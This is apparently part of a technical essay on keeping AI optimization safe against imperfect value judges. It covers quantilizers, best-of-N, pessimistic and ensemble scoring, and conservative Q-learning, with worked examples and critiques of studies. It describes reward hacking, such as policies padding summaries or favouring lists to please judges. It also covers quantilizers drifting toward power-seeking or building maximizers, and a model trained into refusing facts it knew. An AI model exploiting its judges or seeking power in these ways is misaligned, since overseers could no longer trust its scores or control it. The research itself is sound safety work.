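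The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The theory gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower true value. Even so, the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in that game.

The theory describes an exact quantilizer, and Carey points out that these networks only approximated one from a limited set of attempts. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The networks' pinball scores also didn't clearly rise as q fell, so the networks probably didn't learn to reproduce the play they were imitating. The Mountain Car and Video Pinball results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to imitate a few examples than of the value of drawing from the top fraction.

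### Quantilizing every step of a long plan

The cap of 1/q applies to each draw. If an agent quantilizes every step of a plan separately, the caps multiply, and after T steps the whole sequence can be up to (1/q)^T times more likely than under the base distribution. With a q of 0.5, that factor can reach about a million over 20 steps.

Suppose a purchasing agent places 20 orders, imitating people who use two suppliers equally often. Those people would give all 20 orders to the cheaper supplier about once in a million times. If the agent scores suppliers by price and quantilizes each order separately with a q of 0.5, it does so every time. This at most doubles the expected harm from faults in individual orders, but it can make harm from depending completely on one supplier a million times more likely.

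Builders could set q so that the cap for the whole plan stays fixed. To keep a plan of 1,000 steps within a factor of 100, an agent would need a q of about 0.995 at each step. It would then discard only the worst 0.5% of its options each time, which would make it nearly a pure imitator. Ranking complete plans and drawing one from the best fraction works much better under the same cap, because the agent can be selective about the few choices that matter. But this requires a way to score a complete plan before the agent acts, including what it would do if something unexpected happened.

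Even sampling from complete plans may be a mistake when many of them lead to the same state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can stay in any state, where the observed reward is false in a few states. The agent instead picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards and high rewards are reasonably common, it loses at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. A maximizer can lose nearly all the reward under the same conditions.

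The same paper shows why drawing randomly among high-scoring policies may not work. If a false state is easy to reach, many policies collect its reward, and a random draw will probably pick one of them. In one example, a single action leads to a good state, and all the others lead to a false state that reports a slightly higher reward. A random choice among actions usually leads to the false state, while a random choice between the two states is right half the time. The paper's general remedy is to select policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states, though it describes this algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

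Taylor's bound still holds in such cases, but it gives little protection. The base distribution is already harmful because it often leads to the bad state, and the bound allows 1/q times that harm.

### Best-of-N as a near relative

Engineers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 plans from a language model, scoring them, and picking one of the top 100 at random. Best-of-N is simpler because it keeps only the highest-scoring of N draws.

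Best-of-N can choose a plan only if the plan appears among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times the plan's base probability. Its density ratio to the base distribution is therefore at most N, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as that of any other method under this cap, including best-of-N. With N = 100, there is a 37% chance that none of the best-of-N draws comes from the top 1%, whereas the quantilizer always samples from it.

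Its KL divergence from the base distribution is commonly given as

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, suppose a plan scores higher than a fraction u of the base distribution. Best-of-N makes the plan N · u^(N−1) times likelier, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the formula. This assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. In the three-plan example, the true divergence cannot exceed 9.2 nats, the value for always picking type C, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

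For an N of 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the corresponding quantilizer. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-N takes about 60,000 draws for every plan chosen, and reaching 20 takes about 1.3 billion. This requirement is a safeguard of sorts, because it limits how far best-of-N can go in practice. Reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence without drawing so many plans for each choice.

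In the three-plan example, best-of-N gives an expected true value of 0.52 with 10 draws, 0.58 with 100 and −0.23 with 1,000. About 100 draws is best, but the best quantilizer reaches 0.69. Best-of-N does worse because it often returns an ordinary plan, and drawing more plans to avoid this also makes type C plans more likely to be drawn.

### What coverage and judge error allow

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze how well any method can do if it only samples from a reference policy and scores the samples with an imperfect judge. They measure the method's regret, which is how far its expected true value falls below that of some better policy. Two quantities determine how small the regret can be.

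One is the judge's mean squared error under the base distribution, written ε². The other is a coverage coefficient, C, which is the better policy's average density ratio relative to the reference policy and equals one plus its chi-squared divergence. A high C means poor coverage, because the reference policy rarely produces what the better policy would choose. A policy that always picks type B has a C of 100.

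For any method, Huang and colleagues prove that some judge with error ε and some set of true values give

regret ≥ ¼ · √( C · ε² )

The result applies to C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows. If the judge is typically wrong by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret can be at least 0.05 when C is 100 and at least 0.5 when C is 10,000. More sampling can't remove this limit, because it yields more plans and scores but no new information about true values.

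For best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, they prove an upper limit that, leaving out constant factors, is

regret ≲ C · ln(1/ε) / N + √( N · ε² )

The first term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good plan. The second grows, because the average density ratio of best-of-N can be as high as N. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used for chi-squared penalties then allows the judge's average error on the chosen plans to reach √(N · ε²). N therefore controls both how widely the method searches and how far it departs from the reference policy.

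Huang and colleagues construct cases with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-N does grow this way, so the growing term isn't just a weakness of the proof. They also show that for every N there is a case where best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would have a regret of about ε. If ε is 0.001, these regrets are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

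Best-of-N is nearly optimal under a stricter coverage condition, which requires the better policy's density ratio to be modest for every plan, not only on average. Policies that concentrate heavily on a few excellent plans often fail it.

### Stopping the decline with rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of sampling from the distance allowed. It aims for the same kind of policy as a chi-squared penalty:

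p(x) / b(x) = max{ 0, ( s(x) − λ ) / β }

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. No training is needed. The algorithm samples from this policy as follows:

1. Draw N plans from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the density ratios of these plans average one.
3. Go through a set of draws in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest ratio possible.
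4. Return the first plan accepted, or one more random draw if none is.

The third step is rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from one distribution by discarding some draws from another. A plan with half the largest possible ratio has a 50% chance of acceptance when the algorithm considers it. The algorithm returns the first plan it accepts rather than searching for a higher score, so additional draws bring the output closer to the intended policy without moving it further from the reference policy. For a fixed β, the guarantee therefore holds for every sufficiently large N. With the right β, the guarantee matches the lower limit on regret up to a constant factor, but choosing that β requires knowing C and ε.

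The number of draws needed is roughly proportional to 1/β for scores between 0 and 1. Rejection sampling for a KL penalty could take e^(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with four reward models as judges. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the reference policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws, and the new algorithm had the same budget.

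| Judge | Judge's parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest judge, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy kept rising. The methods did about equally well with the two largest judges. On two other sets of test questions, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

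The comparison somewhat favors the new algorithm, because the table uses its best β but a fixed, large N for best-of-N. But math answers are either right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues point out that best-of-N should be close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference when grading is finer, for example when a grader also checks the proof behind an answer. Plans that vary widely in quality may be closer to the case with finer grading.

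### Objections to quantilization

The oldest worry about a quantilizer is that it is only as safe as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the method's appeal with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected the heap. But the paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. This happens in the three-plan example when q falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

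The usual reply is that builders need to know only how often harmful plans occur, not which plans are harmful. This works well for moderate harms that show up in testing, but less well for catastrophes. If one plan in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 may select such a plan as often as once in 10,000 draws, and over 10,000 uses the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate would take about 3 million trusted verdicts. The problem is harder when the plans come from a model trained to imitate people, because the quantilizer can amplify actions that those people never take.

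A quantilizer can also behave much like a maximizer limited to short messages. Suppose the base distribution favors short messages and a message can be a computer program. The best n-bit message then has a probability of roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q of about 2^−n always sends that message or one that scores at least as well. Conversely, if a fixed procedure generates a long list of random plans, one of the first 2^n or so will probably be in the top 2^−n, and a maximizer can identify it by its position in the list using about n bits. The two agents therefore achieve similar scores, and a short message from a capable maximizer might be dangerous, for instance if it contains instructions for people to run a harmful program.

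The first half of this argument depends on the base distribution. People rarely respond to a request for a plan with an unexplained program, however short, so a distribution based on human plans can make such messages far rarer than would be expected from their length. The argument also allows the two agents to differ by a constant number of bits, and ten bits correspond to a factor of about 1,000 in q. The argument is a good reason not to use a distribution over arbitrary programs, but it barely applies to one over ordinary plans.

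A different concern is that most goals favor staying alive and gaining resources, because these keep more outcomes available. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this tendency holds for quantilizers and best-of-N as well as for maximizers. In one of its examples, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If three different values are assigned to death, the cherry and the apple in every possible order, the best outcome requires survival in two thirds of the cases. More generally, when one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many of these assignments favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

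The proof for these two methods assumes that every outcome is equally likely under the base distribution. Under that assumption, even a random choice favors the larger set, so the tendency is present before the judge has any influence. If plans to seize control are one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 chooses one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. This reply is weaker for milder forms of power, because people's ordinary plans often involve raising money or gaining influence, and a quantilizer can make those plans much more common.

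*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to simply sampling from a language model, since any gain in power brings a matching loss of safety. It also suggests that a larger model trained for longer would probably be a better use of the computing power, because a q of 0.001 requires about 1,000 samples for each plan but provides only about ten bits of selection. One commenter replied that quantilizing is meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model itself, in cases where the training data are safe and the task needs little selection. The same commenter suggested training a second model on the selected plans to avoid repeating the sampling for every request. Another noted that if the training data include scores, engineers can ask the model directly for plans in the top 5%.

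Taylor's paper also proposes targeted impact as a way to avoid the trade-off between power and safety. MIRI describes it as requiring low impact only within a chosen domain, so the quantilizer can have large effects elsewhere. The essay's author couldn't see how the resulting algorithm differs from ordinary quantilization.

A quantilizer might also build or become something that doesn't quantilize. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or creates other agents. MIRI replies that building a maximizer is itself a plan, and if such plans are rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer will seldom choose one, however well the maximizer would perform. How rare they are depends on the work. A town planner hardly ever responds to a task by building an autonomous agent, but a programmer often writes code that searches for the highest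 score, and a quantilizer based on programmers' plans could write such code far more often.

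## Lowering scores where the judge is uncertain

A quantilizer treats all its top-scoring plans alike, even if some scores rest on much better evidence than others. Builders often know which scores are better supported. For example, a panel may have judged hundreds of plans similar to one candidate and none similar to another. The second plan's score deserves less trust, so pessimistic scoring lowers it more. An unfamiliar plan can still be chosen, but only if its score is still high after the reduction.

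Most pessimistic methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without trying any actions itself.

### Why offline errors go uncorrected

Suppose a hospital wants a better rule for setting drug doses. It has ten years of records but can't experiment on patients. A standard approach is to estimate a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The algorithm works backward through time, so the value of today's dose is today's result plus the estimated value of tomorrow's best dose.

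*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why this goes wrong. The algorithm looks for the dose with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick doses that doctors never gave and whose estimates happen to be too high. It then uses that overestimate to calculate the value of the day before. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the dose, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but offline it can't try the dose, so the mistake isn't corrected. If the highest estimate is 1 point too high at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors can add up to about 99 points.

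A search against a fixed judge has the same problem. The trusted verdicts from validation serve as the record, and nobody carries out the highest-scoring plan to check its score before relying on that score.

### A lower confidence bound

The simplest pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of error from each estimate. Suppose one kind of plan averages 0.6 over 100 trials and another averages 0.7 over 4, and individual results have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard errors are 0.03 and 0.15. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.54 and 0.40, so the well-tested plan scores higher.

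The general guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. Let s(x) be the judge's score for plan x, and suppose the judge's error on x is never more than u(x). The rule picks the plan with the highest s(x) − u(x). That plan is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of any other plan. And a plan's lower bound is never more than 2u(x) below its true value. Therefore, for every plan x,

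true value of the chosen plan ≥ true value of x − 2u(x)

When scores are lowered for uncertainty, the loss relative to the best plan depends only on how uncertain the builders are about that plan. If the unadjusted scores are maximized instead, the loss also depends on the uncertainty about the plan chosen. Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to probabilities rather than scores in their pessimistic imitator.

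In the three-plan example, the judge overrates type C by 11 points, so the guarantee requires a margin of at least 11 for that type. A margin of 11 would lower type C's score to −10, and type B would win. If the builders instead used a margin of 0.1 for both types, type C would win by 0.9 to 0.7. The builders therefore need a margin that is large where the judge is badly wrong, which is hard to find.

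### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' method avoids estimating a separate margin for every action. During training, it pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favors and pushes up the values of actions in the record, while still fitting the recorded results. In the simplest case, each update gives

conservative value = estimated value − α · ( p(a) / b(a) − 1 )

where p(a) is the action's probability under the new policy, b(a) is its frequency in the record, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An action that is five times as common under the new policy as in the record loses 4α. An action that has become less common gains up to α.

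The average of this penalty over the actions the policy takes is α times the chi-squared divergence. So when a policy makes a single choice, such as picking one plan, conservative Q-learning assigns it the same value as a chi-squared penalty would. When the policy makes a series of choices, conservative Q-learning also subtracts the discounted penalties for later states.

Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the average conservative value of the policy's actions is very likely at or below their true average in every state in the record. The method may still overrate individual actions, especially those that are common in the record. A stricter version omits the upward push and guarantees a lower bound for every action, but it underestimates values more. A larger record requires a smaller α, because the penalty only has to outweigh sampling error.

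The guarantee only partly carries over to value judges. The proof covers mistakes from having too few results, and assumes the recorded rewards measure what people care about. It gives no protection if the panel that supplied the trusted verdicts was wrong.

Policies trained this way often earned two to five times as much reward as those from earlier offline methods. Later researchers have tried to make the method less pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) estimate values over several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the record. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as that earlier policy.

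### Penalties on an uncertain simulator

Another approach trains a simulator on the record and then trains the policy inside it. The danger is that the policy will find a situation where the simulator wrongly predicts a large reward. *MOPO* (2020) therefore lowers the reward at each simulated step:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and u(s, a) estimates how wrong the simulator is about what happens next. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's value in the penalized simulator is at most its real value. The real value of the best policy in that simulator is then at least the real value of any other policy minus 2λ times the total uncertainty that other policy would encounter. This extends the guarantee for a lower confidence bound to a series of steps.

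Nobody knows the simulator's true error, so engineers typically estimate it by training several simulators and measuring how much their predictions disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. But *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the original experiments used only the largest noise any simulator predicted. That measures how random the simulators predict the world to be, which can differ greatly from their actual error. The approach has still proved useful, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a version of the penalty to train real robots from recorded data.

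MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead of a gradual penalty. When the simulators disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated run ends with a very low reward. With this rule, a policy's simulated value is approximately a lower bound on its real value. How far the learned policy falls short of the best one depends on how likely the best policy is to enter the region where the simulators disagree by more than the threshold.

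### Conservative scores for new designs

Design problems are closer to choosing a plan, because they involve a single choice and a learned score. For example, an engineer might have measurements for several thousand proteins and want a better one. In *Conservative Objective Models*, Trabucco and colleagues (2021) search for the scoring model's weaknesses while they train it. They change each recorded design in whatever direction raises its predicted score. They then train the model to score the changed designs lower and the recorded ones higher, while still fitting the measurements.

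If the penalty is strong enough and certain assumptions about how the network learns hold, the model's average score for the designs the search finds is no higher than their true average. Builders of a value judge could use the same method to lower the scores of type C plans without having any verdicts on them, provided their search found such plans. They would also lower the scores of any excellent unfamiliar plans the search found, because nothing in the record distinguishes those from type C plans.

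### Several judges instead of one

Builders can also use several value judges and treat disagreement among them as a sign of limited evidence. Suppose three judges all give type B its true value of 0.8. The table shows four ways to combine their scores for type C.

| Rule | Scores of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4 | Three scores of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.4 | 1.0 |
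| Lowest score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.82 | 1.0 |

When the judges disagree, type B wins if the rule is to subtract one standard deviation or take the lowest score. Type C still wins under the mean, and it narrowly wins under the variance penalty because half the variance is only 0.18. When the judges all give type C a score of 1.0, it wins under every rule.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty on small chatbots. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Each panel had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some tests, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

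In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the gold score never declined under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the panel's mean score when the labels were noisy. Panels achieved a final gold score about 30% higher than a typical single judge with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single judge, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably.

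Comparing judges also requires a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so one judge's scores could all be 5 points higher than another's even if the two agree on which answer is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that taking the lowest score then makes no sense, and they add a training term that keeps each pair of scores centered near zero.

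### One formula for the three rules

The rules that Coste and colleagues tested turn out to be special cases of one formula, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*:

combined score = −β · ln( average over the judges of exp( −score / β ) )

In the derivation, an imagined adversary chooses the judges' weights to make the weighted average score as low as possible, with a penalty of β for every nat of KL divergence from equal weights. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score.

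The variance penalty falls between these extremes. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The table applies both versions to scores of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4.

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.80 |
| Approaching zero | 0.40 | no lower limit |

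At a β of 0.1, the variance penalty gives type C a score far below the lowest of the three judges' scores, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low. Choosing a rule therefore also means choosing an assumption about how wrong the judges might be. Taking the mean ignores their uncertainty, taking the lowest score allows for any error within their range, and applying the variance penalty assumes their errors follow a bell curve.

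Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β in the variance penalty as in the KL penalty, so that builders don't have to tune it separately, though they note that the two values could differ. Past experiments don't fit this suggestion well. Coste and colleagues found that a variance weight of 0.5 worked best with best-of-N, which corresponds to a β of 1. Their successful reinforcement learning runs used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula would give a variance weight of 50. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning the weight by hand makes up for badly calibrated uncertainty. Small panels also measure uncertainty poorly. With five judges, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

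The paper also shows that pessimism doesn't follow from Korbak and colleagues' reading of the KL penalty as Bayesian updating. If one averages the evidence factor exp(score/β) over the judges, uncertainty raises the combined score. At a β of 0.5, type C's score would rise from 1.0 to 1.22, because even a small chance of a very high score raises the average a lot. Builders who want caution have to add it as a separate assumption, such as the imagined adversary.

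### Errors that all the judges share

If every judge gives type C a score of 1.0, the unified formula returns 1.0 for any β. The protection a panel gives therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The reward models had nearly equal accuracy in validation. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

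A panel of judges could exploit these differences. In a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the answers selected by a typical single judge above ordinary answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for a panel of five judges from one pretraining run and 90% for a panel from five runs. How the panel's scores were combined made little difference, and taking the mean usually worked best or nearly so.

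Some reward hacking survived even in the more varied panels. Chatbots trained to be helpful began to write about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. All the judges in a panel rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that panels tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the judges may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

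Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error common to all the judges. Three scores of 1.0 fit a plan worth −10 that every judge overrates by 11 just as well as they fit a plan worth 1.0 that every judge scores correctly. Any calculation from the scores gives the same answer in both cases, so better statistics can't tell them apart. That requires outside evidence, such as a trusted verdict.

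The same paper shows how much a panel reduces the part of the error that search can exploit. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

As the number of judges J grows, the variance of the panel's average error approaches ρσ², so adding judges can't remove the correlated part of the error. Disagreement among the judges reflects only the uncorrelated part. A high correlation therefore makes the panel less accurate and its members more likely to agree.

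*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that level, nine judges carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that number above 2.6.

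All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation, and the number of effective votes was similar on three other datasets.

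Experiments with search suggest the same conclusion. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Choosing by the plain mean of the judges' scores gave a correct answer 10% of the time, and five other rules, including the lowest score and an uncertainty penalty, ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%. These differences are within the margin of error, and the model writing the answers solved only 3% of problems, so a stronger test might show a difference between the rules. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgment of four language models. Its math accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the panel's score kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against a panel with a shared bias converges to the policy that best suits the bias, which is consistent with this result.

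### When the judges share a doubt

Judges can also make the same mistakes about good answers, and pessimism makes these mistakes more harmful. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

At its default cutoff, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted too many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance raised the cutoff until it accepted only 35% of the model's original answers. The judge now had to be more than 98% confident, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it gave a 96% chance of being correct. Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, a Llama model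 with 8 billion parameters refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known. It hadn't forgotten them, since it got 94% right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 31% of the questions about former capitals it had known when they rejected none of the 12, and 85% when they rejected four. Standard measures such as accuracy and the share of questions refused didn't reveal the problem, because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds.

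Using a panel of judges didn't help much. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too, and training on a majority vote of five judges removed 85% of the category for one model and 95% for another. The experiment used a strict cutoff, but subtracting a margin from the scores could have the same effect. If all the judges are slightly unsure about an unfamiliar type of plan, a policy trained on their lowered scores could learn to avoid the whole type, including plans the judges would have approved.

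### Penalizing unfamiliarity directly

Since judges can agree on a mistake, some researchers measure how unusual a response is instead of how much judges disagree about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that encourages agents to explore. It trains a small network, called the predictor, to reproduce the output of a fixed network. The predictor does well on inputs like those it was trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. An exploring agent earns a bonus where the prediction error is large, whereas Yu and colleagues subtract the error from the judge's score:

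cautious score = judge score − λ · prediction error

In this method, the fixed network is the first part of the reward model, so the predictor learns to reproduce how the reward model represents typical responses. Training the predictor requires only prompts and the language model's own responses, with no verdicts.

The experiment used best-of-N, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writing the answers and the OASST reward model as the judge. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K math problems. The other two tests were MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

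| Test | Selection by | Best result at any N | Result at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Judge score | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Prediction error | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Judge score | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Prediction error | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Judge score | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Prediction error | 22.9 | 22.1 |
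| BIG-Bench Hard | Both | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline from drawing more answers. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as steady as more answers are drawn, although their figures include a drop of 1.5 points from the best result. They also consider the penalty better than InferenceTimePessimism, because that method restricts all rare responses equally, whether or not the judge is likely to misjudge them.

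The results on the other two tests are harder to interpret, because the best method on both was to select by prediction error alone, which means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the judge. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the judge's score to the penalty halved the accuracy at N = 512, so ignoring a judge this unreliable works better than lowering its scores.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the judge gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that also ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th out of 1,000. The penalty favors typical answers, which follow the format, and this helps in a test that looks for the final answer in a set place. An excellent plan may be unusual in its substance, and the penalty would lower its score too.

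When a randomly initialized fixed network replaced the reward model's own features, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the original method. A more accurate predictor wasn't better, because it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers and so failed to mark them as unusual. Yu and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the method beats ordinary best-of-N when true value is a linear function of a response's features.

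All these tests selected from answers that an unchanged model had written. A policy trained against the cautious score could learn to produce bad answers that the predictor treats as typical, and the experiments don't show how easy that would be.

### A claim that conservative training backfires

*Pessimism's Paradox*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that more conservative training leads to more reward hacking later. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded preferences, using a weight β to keep it near the reference policy. They then trained it further against the average score of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured hacking by adding up the periods when the judge score was ahead of accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. The total was 31.1 for a β of 0.31, 43.0 for a β of 1 and 145.8 for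 a β of 2.38.

"Conservative" here means staying close to the reference policy in the first stage. In the second stage, the policy maximized the plain mean of the judges' scores, with nothing subtracted for disagreement. The experiment therefore doesn't test pessimistic scoring, though it does test a common assumption behind it, that a policy which starts closer to familiar behavior will exploit a judge less.

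Three settings are very little evidence, because three numbers will fall in increasing order by chance one time in six and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the earlier training from that of the later penalty.

The measure is unstable because it divides accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant, which is there to avoid dividing by zero. In the least conservative run, the gap between the judge score and accuracy fell as low as −3 million on this measure. That would happen if accuracy was zero in the first batch and later reached about 36%, which would be an improvement. The paper interprets negative gaps as a sign that the judges overestimate performance, but by its own definition they mean that accuracy rose more than the judge score did.

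The proposed explanation also conflicts with some of the measurements. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a policy's responses less varied, that the judges are unfamiliar with these responses, and that the policy exploits the resulting disagreement. But the three policies were almost equally varied before the second stage, with entropies of about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one became slightly more varied during that stage. Its responses were also closer to the judges' training data than those of the other two. Only the disagreement among the judges changed as the explanation predicts, rising from 1.80 to 2.09. The paper also contradicts its own proof, stating that a higher β can't increase entropy when the proof in the appendix shows that a higher β can't decrease it.

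The effect could still be real, but showing that would require testing more values of β, with several runs at each, and applying the same penalty to every policy in the second stage.

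## Extending the tested region in steps

The other limits keep a search away from unfamiliar plans, but only new verdicts can show whether the judge is right about them. Builders who can collect more verdicts can enlarge the validated region by repeating a loop of five steps:

1. Optimize against the judge under a limit, for example with a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of the base distribution.
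2. Sample plans from the optimized policy.
3. Get trusted verdicts on those plans.
4. Correct the judge wherever its scores and the verdicts disagree.
5. Optimize again with the corrected judge, make the resulting policy the new base distribution, and start over.

The new verdicts extend the region where the judge has been validated. The last step moves the anchor, the policy from which the distance limit is measured. Developers can do either without the other, as in several of the experiments below.

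### Why a short step exposes errors

In the three-plan example, a sample of 100 plans from the base distribution has about a 1% chance of including a type C plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes type C plans 100 times more common, which raises that chance to about 63%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 plans from the quantilizer, compared with 30,000 from the base distribution. Because an optimizer tends to select plans the judge overrates, its output is a good place to look for the judge's mistakes.

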